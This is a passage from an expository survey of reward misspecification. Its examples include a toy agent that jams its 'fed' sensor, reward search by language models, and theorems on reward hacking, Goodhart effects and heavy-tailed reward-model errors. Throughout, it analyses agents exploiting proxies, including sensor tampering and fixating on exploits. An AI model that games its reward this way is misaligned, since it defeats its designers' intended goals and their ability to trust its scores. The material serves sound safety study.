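Evolved rewards can still go wrong in new surroundings. Singh and colleagues mention that animals with no unmet needs will work enthusiastically for electrical stimulation of the brain, something their ancestors never encountered. This resembles Alice's robot and the lava, except that natural selection could correct the animals' error. If electrodes became common in the wild, animals that preferred them to mating would leave fewer descendants, and selection would start to work against the preference. Nothing similar corrects a laboratory's score, so someone has to notice that it is wrong.

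### When a proxy is good enough

By the 2e guarantee, an imperfect objective causes only a small loss if P is close to V on every policy available to the agent. People seldom have evidence that P is this close on every policy. They usually compare P with their own judgment on a sample of behaviour and report how well the two agree on average.

A small average error in P can hide a large error on the policy the agent chooses. Suppose an agent can choose among 1,000 policies, and P is off by 0.1 on 999 of them and by 1 on the last. The average error is 0.1009, barely more than if the last policy were like the rest. A designer who checked 100 policies at random would miss the bad one nine times out of ten. But the agent picks the policy with the highest P, so if the error makes that the bad policy, the agent will pick it every time.

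The designer also has to show again for each stronger agent that P is close to V, including on policies that nobody has seen yet. How much the designer can lose depends on how P and V are related. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives exact conditions under which endlessly optimising an incomplete proxy makes the designer arbitrarily worse off.

Closeness on every policy is sufficient but not necessary. If P had given the exploit 0.7 instead of 1.0, e would be 0.7 and the guarantee would still be empty, yet the agent would do careful work because that would have the highest P. The exact regret shows why:

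$$V(\pi_V)-V(\pi_P) = \left[V(\pi_V)-P(\pi_V)\right] + \left[P(\pi_V)-P(\pi_P)\right] + \left[P(\pi_P)-V(\pi_P)\right].$$

The middle bracket is never positive, because π_P has the highest P. So a loss can arise only if P underrates the best policy or overrates the one the agent picks, and errors on other policies cause no loss.

This leads to a less demanding condition. Suppose that P overrates no available policy by more than a, and underrates some good policy g by at most b. The agent's policy then has an intended value of at least V(g) − a − b. The limit on overrating has to cover every available policy, because the designer does not know in advance which one the agent will pick, but the limit on underrating has to hold for only one good policy. A designer could meet both limits with a cautious P that assigns low values to unfamiliar policies and rates one well-understood way of doing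 the job about right. However, the agent will then also pass over unfamiliar policies that are better than g, and finding such policies is often the reason for building a strong agent.

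## Limited agents whose rewards are chosen by a proxy score

A well-chosen reward brings a limited agent closer to the highest achievable value of the score the designer uses to choose the reward. If that score is a proxy, reward design can lead a weak agent to an exploit it would never have found by maximising the proxy directly.

### A sensor that jams

In a constructed example of this, an agent lives in a ring-shaped corridor with two feeding spots three squares apart. When it eats the worm at one spot, a new worm appears at the other. Each new worm takes three moves to reach and one step to eat, so steady foraging yields one worm every four steps.

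V is the number of worms eaten per step over a long life. The designer cannot count worms, so P is the share of steps on which a sensor reads "fed". A meal makes the sensor read "fed" for one step. A pad on the far side of the ring, seven steps from either feeding spot, jams the sensor. Once the agent steps on it, the sensor reads "fed" on every later step.

Suppose first that the agent's reward is P itself and that it plans d steps ahead. If two plans have the same total reward, it chooses the one that yields reward sooner, and if moving would earn nothing, it stays where it is. Just after a meal, it has two plans worth comparing. Foraging gives one reading for every full four steps within the horizon. Going to the pad takes seven steps and then gives d − 7 readings.

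At depth 8, foraging beats the pad 2 to 1. At depth 9 they tie, and the planner forages because the first worm comes sooner. At depth 10 the pad beats foraging 3 to 2, and its lead grows with depth. So planners of depth 4 to 9 forage and score 0.25 on both P and V. Deeper planners walk to the pad and stay there, so P tends to 1 and V to 0. Planners of depth 1 to 3 have no worm within their horizon after a meal, so they stay put and score 0 on both measures.

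Suppose the designer now uses P to choose the agent's reward. One candidate gives +1 for each step toward the pad and −1 for each step away from it. Even a depth-1 planner can follow this reward to the pad, which jams the sensor. P then tends to 1, so no other reward can score higher.

If the designer could choose the reward by V, a good choice would be P with two corrections. The first adds 0.01 for each step toward the next worm and subtracts 0.01 for each step away. The second subtracts 1 for every "fed" reading after the agent has touched the pad. With this reward, planners of every depth forage.

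| Planning depth | Reward is P | Reward chosen by P | Reward chosen by V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | P = 0, V = 0 | P = 1, V = 0 | P = 0.25, V = 0.25 |
| 4 to 9 | P = 0.25, V = 0.25 | P = 1, V = 0 | P = 0.25, V = 0.25 |
| 10 or more | P = 1, V = 0 | P = 1, V = 0 | P = 0.25, V = 0.25 |

The convergence result holds here, since a different reward adds nothing to P from depth 10 on. Below that depth it adds 0.75 or 1, but none of that gain comes from food. The last column has two corrections. Only planners of depth 1 to 3 need the one that rewards steps toward a worm, and only planners of depth 10 or more need the one that penalizes the pad.

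### Limits as accidental protection

When an agent rewarded with P plans to depth 9 or less, the designer sees no sign of trouble, because P and V agree on everything the agent does. The short horizon unintentionally protects V, and a designer who sees only the scores cannot tell. Either deeper planning or a better-scoring reward removes this protection.

This can happen even if the designer doesn't know about the pad. In the foraging experiments with worms in three corridors, the best rewards included a bonus for novelty. A depth-5 planner in the ring whose novelty bonus is large enough to outweigh food will keep moving to squares it has not visited lately, so it will cross the pad on its first lap. Its P will then be higher than that of any forager that doesn't jam the sensor. A designer who tries a few weights for food and novelty and keeps the pair with the highest P will therefore choose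 a reward that leads the agent to jam the sensor.

A wrong model of the world can protect V in the same way, for instance if the agent's map shows a wall in front of the pad. But Sorg and colleagues prove that a rich enough reward can overcome an arbitrarily bad model. If the reward has a separate entry for every observation and action, the designer can set the entries so that planning with the bad model produces any chosen policy that depends on the current observation. They tested this in the three-corridor grid with agents whose fixed map left out the walls between the corridors. Learning took more than ten times as long as with a correct map, but planners of every depth tested eventually reached the best possible score. Overcoming the bad map was useful in that experiment because the score counted worms. In the ring, the same method could remove the map's protection of V by leading the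 agent through the mapped wall to the pad.

### How designers search for rewards

The algorithm behind that experiment, policy gradient for reward design, adjusts the reward while the agent acts. The agent plans with its current reward, whose adjustable numbers are θ, and picks action a with probability μ(a). The designer's objective then pays r. After each step the algorithm makes two updates:

$$z \leftarrow \beta z + \frac{\nabla_\theta\,\mu(a)}{\mu(a)}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, r\, z.$$

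The fraction measures how a small change in each number in θ would have altered the chance of the action just taken. The trace z is a record of these measurements that fades at a rate set by β. When r is positive, the second update moves θ in the direction that makes recent actions more likely, and α sets the size of the move. Computing the fraction requires following the effect of θ through the agent's planning, a calculation that closely resembles planning itself.

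The algorithm evaluates the reward by the outer score, which is the average of r. In the ring, r would be the sensor reading, so the first readings after the jam would reinforce the steps that led to the pad. However, the algorithm usually settles at a local optimum, where no small change to θ improves the score. If the agent forages reliably and never goes near the pad, there are no steps toward the pad to reinforce, so a weak search can protect V by accident, just as a weak agent can.

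Bratman and colleagues put the search inside the agent. One part, the critic, chooses a reward function, and another part, the actor, plans with it. The critic receives the objective reward, so that reward is the outer score. In one version, the critic treats each of 125 candidate rewards like a slot machine with an unknown payout and holds each one fixed for a while, because a reward takes time to affect behaviour. In another version, the critic learns which reward to use in which situation. It effectively sets subgoals for a simulated taxi, and reaching these takes far less computing time than planning the whole trip.

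Bratman and colleagues point out that the slot-machine analogy is imperfect, because trying one reward can change the scores that other rewards can get. The jammed sensor is an extreme case. Once the agent has crossed the pad under any trial reward, all later candidates score 1, and the critic can no longer use the scores to distinguish good rewards from bad.

The largest test was the board game Othello, with 1 point for a win, half a point for a draw and none for a loss. The critic learned weights for the 64 squares of the board, and agents using these weights beat agents that planned with the objective alone, given the same computing time. All the games were against one fixed opponent. If the designer wants an agent that plays well against anyone, this outer score is a proxy, because a win that exploits a quirk of that opponent counts as much as a win through good play.

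*Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) combines a primary reward, which measures success, with an auxiliary reward that encodes a designer's hints. An inner loop trains a policy on a weighted mixture of the two plus a learned term. An outer loop adjusts the mixture to raise the trained policy's return on the primary reward alone. Once the inner loop has converged, its update is zero, and after a small change in the mixture the policy must shift by just enough to keep the update at zero. The algorithm uses this condition to calculate the shift and so determine which way to adjust the mixture.

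The outer loop also includes a small penalty for relying on a discount factor close to 1. The penalty favours reward mixtures that can lead even a short-sighted agent, one that gives little weight to later rewards, to wherever the primary reward is highest. This helps if the primary reward is right, but in the ring it would lead a short-sighted agent to the pad.

*Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) includes a family of methods in which a teacher already knows the best policy for the task's original reward. The teacher designs a simpler and more informative reward that helps a learner find such a policy sooner. One requirement, invariance, is that the best policies for the new reward are also best for the original one. Invariance stops the teacher from introducing new mistakes, but it also preserves any mistake in the original reward. For example, if the original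 reward were the sensor count, a teacher who knew the best policy for it would teach the learner to jam the sensor.

### Language models that write reward code

Since 2023, language models have taken over much of the search for rewards. Eureka, the system whose humanoid threw its package, trains a policy on each reward in a batch, keeps the best reward and uses a language model to improve it. According to *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026), Eureka matched human experts in 83% of 29 simulated environments.

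*RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the keep-the-best rule with a tree search, in which the model can return to earlier attempts, combine parts of good ones or try something deliberately different. The outer score is each task's evaluation metric, such as forward speed for a four-legged "ant" or success rate for a pair of robot hands. The paper says this metric measures the policy's "real performance", which treats P and V as the same.

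A separate reward can matter a great deal for an ordinary learning algorithm. The ant scored 0.14 when its reward was its forward speed, 6.75 with a reward written by human experts, and 7.10 with the best code from the tree search, which used GPT-4o as the writer. On a scale where rewarding the metric directly counts as 0 and the human reward as 1, the system averaged 2.68 over seven tasks. However, more than half of the total comes from one cabinet task on which the human reward had barely helped, and without that task the average is about 1.3. The system still made large gains over rewarding the metric directly on all seven tasks, but the gains are measured only by that metric, so a fast but damaging gait would count as a success.

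Other recent systems change how the model searches or what it searches for. *R^2E* (2026) gives parallel generators different roles so that they propose different kinds of reward. *EvoNav* (2026) evolves rewards for robot navigation and shows the model the raw value of each metric instead of a ranking, so that it can work on one weakness at a time. LEARN-Opt, the system in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025), has the language model design the metrics as well as the reward, using a written description of the task and raw data from the runs, so nobody has to define success in advance. But if the model misreads the description, the reward and the score used to check it may contain the same mistake.

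| Method | What proposes the reward | Outer score |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient for reward design | gradient steps during the agent's life | designer's objective reward |
| Nested search | critic inside the agent | designer's objective reward |
| Behaviour alignment | gradient through completed training | return on the primary reward |
| Teacher-driven design | teacher who knows the best policy | task's original reward |
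| RF-Agent | language model with tree search | task metric |
| EvoNav | language model with evolutionary search | navigation metrics |
| LEARN-Opt | language model | metrics the model designs |

Each method finds rewards that come closer to maximizing the score in the last column, but none checks that score against V.

### Rewards that fit one learner

Most designers still search for reward functions by hand. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts, and 92% said they had used trial and error to design their most recent reward function. The researchers then studied whether trial and error produces rewards that suit only the learner being used, a problem they call overfitting.

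The computer experiments compared learning algorithms as well as discount factors. Agents trained with one reward earned an average of 232,055 points over training with DDQN, a form of Q-learning that uses neural networks, and 107 points with A2C, another standard algorithm. The best of 107 candidate rewards was the same for both algorithms in only one of the six possible pairs of the four algorithms.

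In the study with 30 participants, each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, and those who placed in the top ten earned a $10 bonus. Participants tried 4.1 different rewards on average. 97% of them rewarded more than the absence of hunger, although every available algorithm could learn from that alone.

To test for overfitting, the researchers replaced each participant's algorithm with three standard ones and used each to test every reward the participant had tried. They counted the final choice as overfit if an earlier reward beat it by at least 20,000 points with any of the three algorithms. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and whose final reward was valid in the easiest layouts, 15 (68%) had overfit. One had tried a reward that earned 138,092 points with DDQN but submitted one that earned 1,031.

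The test is rather strict. With about three discarded rewards and three algorithms, a typical final choice had around nine chances to lose, so even a participant who had found the best reward for their own algorithm could fail. But the threshold is high enough that small random differences would cause few failures, and the computer experiments support the same conclusion.

The participants knew P exactly, so overfitting is a separate problem from misspecification. The two can combine when a designer upgrades the agent but keeps the reward. When food and water were in adjacent corners, the best policy for one participant's reward was also the best for the task. When they were in opposite corners, which was harder, the best policy for that reward was to stay at the water and remain hungry. A learner too weak to find that policy might still eat now and then, whereas a stronger learner would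 find it and stop eating.

Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to state the problem (P) and once as a setting to help the algorithm learn (R). P then stays fixed while R changes with the learner. This does not help the designer find P, and they acknowledge that their method would not readily apply where nobody can specify the true metric.

### When the outer score is closer to V

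Choosing R separately can also repair a faulty reward, provided the outer score is closer to V than the faulty reward is. Gupta and colleagues demonstrated this with CartPole, a standard task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. They gave the agent a bonus for copying a policy that performs very badly. An agent trained on the sum of the primary reward and the bonus scored 9.04, while one trained on a mixture of the two that the outer loop adjusted scored 475.5. The highest score of any method was 500. With a helpful bonus, the sum did slightly better than the adjusted mixture, scoring 498.9 against 487.2.

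A grid task offered 100 points for reaching the goal and 50 for entering the centre square, which gives an agent an incentive to circle the centre forever. The outer loop learned to penalise entering the centre.

The method succeeded because the primary reward was assumed to be right. Suppose instead that the primary reward in the ring is the sensor count, which is a bad objective, and the designer gives a good hint, a penalty for the pad. Cancelling the penalty raises the sensor count, so the outer loop would learn to cancel it, just as it would cancel a bad hint if the primary reward were right.

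Separating the two functions gives designers more room to choose a good outer score. The agent needs its reward at every step, so R has to be quick to compute with few resources. A search that trains a complete policy for each candidate needs only one outer score per policy, so that score can be slow and resource-intensive. Gao and colleagues allowed 80 candidate rewards per task in one set of tasks and 512 in the other, and a person could watch a video for each of 80 candidates. REvolve, an earlier system they used for comparison, was built to use human feedback. They replaced the human feedback with automatic feedback so that the process would need no people, but people were the most likely to notice a thrown package.

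In the ring, the designer could weigh the store of worms at the end of each trial. This measurement comes far too late to guide a depth-1 planner, but it is good enough for choosing among rewards, because the reward that leads to the pad leaves the store full. The weight would also be misleading if the agent could throw worms away uneaten, but the agent in the ring can only move and eat, so the weight agrees with V on everything it can do.

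## When optimising a proxy harder lowers the intended value

In the ring-shaped corridor, a planner that looked nine steps ahead ate worms, but extending its lookahead to ten steps made it jam the sensor and stop eating. Whether V rises or collapses as an agent gets stronger depends on how P and V are related. Researchers have proved theorems for several kinds of relation, with conclusions ranging from a guaranteed gain to a guaranteed catastrophe.

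### Proxies that never mislead

An ideal proxy would never rank two policies the wrong way round. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call P and V hackable if, for some pair of policies, one scores higher on P and the other scores higher on V. Otherwise P and V are unhackable, and an agent can raise P without ever lowering V.

In their example, a robot cleans any combination of three rooms, and V is the number of clean rooms. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. Any combination that scores higher on P leads by at least one room, and the uncounted kitchen can at most cancel that lead in V. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it favours cleaning the attic alone over cleaning the other two rooms.

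The attic-and-bedroom proxy is safe only because the robot either cleans a room or doesn't. If the robot can also act at random, a worse policy can score higher on P. For example, cleaning only the attic, with probability 0.5, scores 0.5 on both P and V, while always cleaning only the kitchen scores 0 on P and 1 on V.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this problem is general. They considered finite environments and all stationary policies, whose action probabilities depend only on the current state. Over these policies, P and V are unhackable only if they produce the same ranking of policies or one of them is trivial, meaning it gives every policy the same score.

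The reason lies in a policy's visit counts, which record how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. Multiplying each count by the reward for that action and adding up the results gives the expected return. P and V are therefore both linear in the visit counts, and each has a fixed direction in which it rises fastest. Let p and v be those two directions, scaled to length 1. If they differ, a small change of the counts in the direction p − v has these effects:

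$$\text{change in } P \propto p\cdot(p-v) = 1-p\cdot v > 0, \qquad \text{change in } V \propto v\cdot(p-v) = p\cdot v-1 < 0.$$

So unless the directions coincide, some change of policy raises P and lowers V. This holds for any policy that can change slightly in every direction. Some policies with nearly the highest P can change this way, so ruling out bad policies doesn't help, and requiring nearly deterministic policies doesn't help either.

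Skalse and colleagues proved that for any finite list of policies, every V has a non-trivial, unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently, for example by treating two of them as equal. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a missing condition, which is that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. The visit counts of just two policies always do, and a non-trivial proxy has to rank those two either as V does or the other way round. The paper also extends the impossibility result to agents that plan with a faulty model of the world, but it gives no matching guarantee for finite lists in that setting.

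For an agent near the P-optimum, the theorem means that some available improvement in P would lower V. The agent may never make that change, and the loss may be tiny. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict, arguably too strict, because it counts reversals that no agent would encounter. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change, but a policy that did so would have a low P and a high V, and would make the pair hackable.

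*Correlated Proxies* (2024) makes a similar objection and proposes a definition under which reward hacking occurs only when V falls below a set threshold. Another way to relax the condition is to compare fewer policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that a repaired proxy is unhackable over two policies, the one that maximises it and a reference policy. This is much weaker than unhackability over all policies, but it ensures that maximising the repaired proxy leaves the designer no worse off than the reference policy would.

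### Why V rises and then falls

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains one form of it with the geometry of visit counts. In a finite environment, the visit counts of all stationary policies fill a shape with flat faces and corners, and every corner corresponds to a deterministic policy. Optimising P means moving through this shape in the direction that raises P fastest. When the path hits a face, it has to turn and follow the face.

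A small example shows what the bend does to V. At every step, an agent picks one of three jobs. Job A is worth 5 on P and 4 on V, job B is worth 4 on P and 5 on V, and job C is worth nothing on either. The agent starts by dividing its time equally among them. P rises fastest if the agent moves time out of C, with two thirds going to A and one third to B. Once the agent has abandoned C, it can raise P only by moving time from B to A, which lowers V.

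| Stage | Time on A | Time on B | Time on C | P | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 3 | 3 |
| C abandoned | 5/9 | 4/9 | 0 | 4.56 | 4.44 |
| Highest P | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 4 |

C scores poorly on both P and V, so both rise as the agent drops it. After that, the agent chooses whichever of A and B has the higher P, even though that option has the lower V. Karwowski and colleagues prove that along the path of steepest ascent, P rises more slowly after every bend. Each bend turns the path further from P's own direction, so the risk that V will start to fall grows with optimisation.

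They also measured how common such drops are. They built grids, trees and random environments, drew pairs of reward functions at random, and blended each pair to make proxies at various distances from V. V rose and later fell in 19.3% of the experiments. This suggests that the effect doesn't depend on specially constructed examples, but it doesn't tell us how often real designers' proxies fail, because designers don't draw them at random. The drops were milder for short-sighted agents, as expected from the ring example.

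Karwowski and colleagues turn the geometry into a rule for when to stop. The designer needs an upper limit θ on the angle between P and V, measured in the directions in which visit counts can change. With η for a policy's visit counts, the rule is to stop at the first policy πᵢ for which

$$\frac{P(\pi_{i+1})-P(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta_{i+1}-\eta_i\rVert} < \sin\theta\,\lVert P\rVert.$$

The left side is the gain in P per unit of change in the visit counts, and ‖P‖ is the largest gain possible without constraints. If the next move makes an angle φ with P, the gain is ‖P‖ cos φ. The worst V the limit allows makes an angle of φ + θ with the move. This V falls when that angle exceeds 90 degrees, which is exactly when cos φ < sin θ.

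In the example with three jobs, the angle is about 22 degrees and its sine is 0.37. Moving time from B to A raises P at only 19% of the full rate, so the rule stops the agent as soon as it has abandoned C. V ends at 4.44 instead of 4. The rule cannot reach the best possible V, which is 5, because the designer doesn't know that B is the better job.

In the experiments, the rule prevented every drop in V. It also stopped optimisation in many cases while V was still rising, because it guards against a drop in any V within the angle θ. The average loss of reward ranged from 10% to 44%, depending on the kind and size of the environment. If the designer sets θ too low, V may fall as far as it would without the rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from expert judgments of V, or from the method and the amount of data behind a learned reward.

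An agent that reaches the highest P ends up at a corner of the shape. If V has a single best corner and P's direction is close enough to V's, P has the same best corner, and the strongest agent does exactly what the designer wants, though V may dip along the way. The example fails this test because A scores higher than B on P.

How close P must be to V depends on the environment, and it may need to be very close. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can visit a terminal goal worth M, after which it spends a very long time in an ordinary state. It can also stay at an instrumental goal, which helps it reach the terminal one. Suppose P equals V plus a reward of M/20 for every step at the instrumental goal. Staying there earns M/20 per step, while going for the terminal goal earns M only once per cycle. If a cycle takes more than 20 steps, an agent that maximises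 P stays at the instrumental goal forever. A reward for reaching water could likewise keep a strong forager at the water.

### Resources that P leaves out

Designers often omit something they value from P. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the world has L attributes. The designer values all of them, but P depends on only some. A constraint limits which combinations of attributes are possible, so past some point an agent can raise one attribute only by lowering another.

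Their example is a system that recommends content. V is the sum of advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. To represent users' limited attention, the squares of these four numbers can add up to at most 100. P counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose these two start at 3 each and the other two at about 6.4 each, so that V is 18.8. As the system raises revenue and engagement equally and lowers the other two equally, V rises to its maximum of 20, when all four are at 5. It then falls to 14.1 by the time revenue and engagement reach 7.07 and the other two reach zero.

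The damage stops there only because this version of the example lets no attribute fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that fully optimising P pushes V below any given level, however low, if the omitted attribute's floor is low enough and the problem meets one condition. The condition is that pushing the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or bad for the designer. Diminishing returns on each attribute, or rising costs, are usually enough to meet it.

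The proof starts from the state with the highest P among all possible states where V is at least some level u. Slightly reducing an omitted attribute in that state to increase one that P counts gives another possible state with a higher P. An agent that gets as close as possible to the highest P must therefore eventually exceed the first state's P, and from then on V is below u. The proof assumes nothing about how the agent searches, so a cleverer or gentler algorithm makes no difference if it optimises P all the way.

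Optimising P harder need not lower V if the trade-off between attributes never gets worse for the designer. Suppose V is the sum of two attributes whose total can't exceed 10, and P counts only one of them. An agent can raise that attribute indefinitely while lowering the other by the same amount, and V stays at 10.

Even when the condition holds, the agent can avoid harm by leaving the omitted attributes unchanged. P then equals V up to a constant on every state the agent can reach, provided the designer has weighted the attributes in P correctly. The designer can also replace P before the exchange starts to lower V. If the agent wastes no resources and P always contains the attributes that currently matter most to the designer, small enough steps raise V. The first remedy requires the agent to detect changes in attributes nobody told it about, and the second requires the designer to notice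 in time when priorities shift.

### Reward models on unfamiliar behaviour

A reward model learns from a set of examples, and engineers check it on similar ones. Karwowski and colleagues remark that training an agent against a learned reward shifts the agent towards behaviour unlike those examples, where the reward may be inaccurate even if it was accurate on the examples.

A short calculation shows how much room this leaves. Let ε be the average size of the reward model's error over the kinds of behaviour in its training data. Suppose a policy π produces no kind of behaviour more than c times as often as the data contains it. Then

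$$|P(\pi)-V(\pi)| \le c\,\varepsilon.$$

A chatbot's reward model might score every answer correctly except one kind, which makes up 1 in 10,000 of the training examples and which it overrates by 10 points. Its average error on the training examples is only 0.001 points, but if the chatbot learns to give only that kind of answer, c is 10,000 and the average error rises to 10 points.

The earlier formula for exact regret limits the loss to at most (c₁ + c₂)ε, where c₁ is the value of c for the best policy and c₂ is its value for the chosen one. If every kind of behaviour makes up at least some minimum share of the data, c is bounded, and a small enough training error ε guarantees a small loss. But if some behaviour makes up only a billionth of the data, ε has to be less than a billionth of the loss the designer can tolerate. If the data lacks some behaviour entirely, no training error is low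 enough to guarantee a small loss.

A strong agent makes this worse because it is better at producing rare behaviour. Engineers who train chatbots usually add a penalty that keeps the chatbot close to its starting point, which keeps c low. How well this penalty works depends on how large the rare errors can get.

### The shape of the error

Suppose policies are random draws, and P is V plus an error. Measure V, P and the error from their averages. If V and the error are independent and both follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, the expected V of a policy that scores p is

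$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid P=p] = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}\;p.$$

If V and the proxy's error have equal variance, a policy that scores 4 points above average on P has an expected V 2 points above average. If the error's variance is nine times that of V, the expected gain is 0.4 points. The expected gain in V is always smaller than the gain in P, but selecting harder on P never lowers expected V.

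Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, drop the assumption of independence. Let a be the variance of V, b the variance of the error and c their covariance, which is negative if the error tends to be high where V is low. Among policies with P above a high cutoff m, expected V is close to

$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\;m.$$

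They assume that V varies more than the error (a > b). Since the covariance c cannot exceed √(ab) in magnitude, a + c is positive and V rises with the cutoff. The correlation between P and V still shrinks towards zero among the top scorers, because their scores barely differ. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign. V keeps improving, although a designer who saw only the shrinking correlation might conclude that P had stopped working.

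Their assumption excludes some important cases. If a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the fraction is −0.5/2, so each extra point on P lowers expected V by a quarter of a point, even though both distributions are still Gaussian. The software agent's exploit fits this pattern because it has a high error and a low V.

The error's tail also matters, meaning how quickly very large errors become rare. A Gaussian has a light tail, while extreme values are much more common in a heavy-tailed distribution. If the error is independent of V and has a heavier tail than V, an extremely high P almost always comes from a huge error. Moderate selection on P can still raise V, but with extreme selection the expected V returns to the average. When V has the heavier tail, a very high P mostly comes from a high V, and *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) concludes that optimisation remains useful.

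*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies the KL penalty that keeps a chatbot close to its starting point. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. If the proxy's error is light-tailed, loosening the penalty lets the best policies reach arbitrarily high intended value V. If the error is heavy-tailed, some policies reach arbitrarily high values of the proxy P with no more V than the original chatbot.

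Suppose, for example, that the chance of an answer's error exceeding x is 1/x², so errors above a million occur once in a trillion answers. A policy that gives such an answer once in a thousand times, and otherwise behaves as before, raises average P by at least 1,000 points. Its KL divergence from the original policy is only about 0.02, so the penalty is small. V stays about the same because nearly all of the answers are unchanged. If the chance of an error above x were instead e⁻ˣ, the same change would have a KL divergence of about 1,000, and the penalty would prevent it.

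Kwa and colleagues searched for extreme scores in existing reward models and found results consistent with light tails, which is mildly reassuring for those models. But they warn that heavy tails are common in other fields and that future sources of reward may have them.

Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a case where V falls to its minimum. The error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest where V is smallest. If the chance of an error above x is 1/x, V averages 1 over all policies but only about 0.01 among those with P above 100. In this construction, a lighter tail lowers the average V further at such extreme scores, to about 0.0001 if the chance is 1/x². The designer therefore needs to know both how heavy the error's tail is and whether the largest errors fall on bad policies.

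### How many bits a safe objective needs

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, by Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, goes further than any of these results, arguing that almost any fixed P leads to catastrophe if the agent is capable enough. The argument covers consequentialist objectives, which score outcomes regardless of how the agent brought them about, so it does not apply to an objective that rewards an agent for copying human actions.

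The designer sends the agent a P that stays fixed. The agent learns everything about its environment and then picks the policy with the highest expected P. V rates every outcome between −1 and 1. To define a catastrophe, Marklund and colleagues use two baselines:

- The contemporary value C is the highest expected V of any policy chosen without knowledge of the environment or of V. A robot with an untrained network for a brain falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless.
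- The primordial value W is the highest expected V from fully optimising a P chosen without such knowledge. A superintelligent robot that maximised the output of a random network might rearrange the world into something nobody would recognise.

They expect C to be well above W, because it takes skill to do great damage. Performance is catastrophic below a threshold T, which the designer sets between W + σ/2 and C. Here σ is the spread in V when an agent optimises the uninformed P.

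Next they ask how much P has to reveal about V. They use mutual information, I(V; P), which measures in bits how much one quantity reveals about another. A designer who sends a message of fixed length has to send at least that many bits. Let α be the attainability of outcomes. For a single outcome, attainability is the highest probability with which a fully informed agent can bring it about, averaged over the possible environments, and α is the largest such value for any outcome. If expected V is to reach T, then under the theorem's assumptions

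$$I(V;P) \ge \frac{1}{\alpha}\,D\!\left(T \,\middle\|\, W+\tfrac{\sigma}{2}\right), \qquad D(x\|y)=x\log_2\frac{x}{y}+(1-x)\log_2\frac{1-x}{1-y}.$$

The factor D grows with the number of bits it takes to pick out one safe outcome. If W + σ/2 is 0.001 and T is 0.5, D is about 4 bits.

The factor 1/α arises because the designer doesn't know which outcomes the agent will be able to reach. If the outcomes are sorted at random into 1,000 groups and only one group will be reachable, the agent will bring about the outcome in that group with the highest P. P therefore needs to rank a safe outcome highest in most groups. Information about one group doesn't help with the others, so the designer has to reveal about 1,000 times as many bits as for one group.

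Marklund and colleagues consider a coding agent that runs an energy grid. They suppose that specifying one outcome, such as a full record of future logs, might take terabytes, and that a plan for all contingencies would need millions or billions of outcomes. No designer could supply that much information.

### Testing the assumptions

The estimate in terabytes is hasty. By the paper's own analysis, D depends on how many bits it takes to find some safe outcome, which can be far fewer than it takes to describe one in full. If half of all outcomes were safe, one bit would be enough. For D to reach terabytes, safe outcomes would have to be rarer than one in 2 to the power of several trillion.

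If W + σ/2 is instead one in a trillion, with T at 0.5, D is about 19 bits. With α at one in a billion, the bound is 19 billion bits, or about 2.4 gigabytes. That fits on a phone, but it is far more than people could convey by comparing pairs of answers. Each comparison reveals at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 19 billion of them. The conclusion may well hold for that method of writing P, but it depends on two quantities that nobody has measured.

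The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so the agent can't infer one outcome's value from another's. In reality, someone who dislikes one blackout will dislike a similar one. Marklund and colleagues therefore prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into known groups and all outcomes in a group have the same value. The bound has the same form, but α becomes the chance of reaching some outcome in a group.

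That could shrink the bound enormously. If a group has a billion members, each reachable with a chance of one in a billion and independently of the rest, the agent can reach at least one of them 63% of the time. The factor 1/α drops from a billion to less than 2. Marklund and colleagues avoid this by treating similar outcomes as either all reachable or all unreachable, so that a larger group is no easier to reach. This assumption plainly fails for some groups. In almost any environment, an agent can leave things roughly as they are by doing nothing, so if "roughly as they are" counts as one group, α is close to 1. A P that put this group at the top would be easy to specify and would avoid catastrophe, but it would make the agent useless.

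Another assumption is that V carries no information about which outcomes the agent can attain. This is also doubtful, because people's wishes developed in the world they live in, but it's hard to say in which direction a correction would go.

The assumption that matters most in practice is that the designer fixes P in advance, without learning anything from the environment in which the agent will act. Designers usually test an agent, see what goes wrong and revise P. Marklund and colleagues recognise that a designer who keeps revising P should need less information at the start. They also point out that many present systems stop learning before release and do not explicitly optimise any objective afterwards. The paper's claim that its results apply to any objective from modern industrial development is therefore stronger than its theorems support. The theorems establish that, if outcomes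 have the assumed structure, a fixed P with too little information about V becomes dangerous when an agent that knows its environment optimises P completely.

### Limiting the agent on purpose

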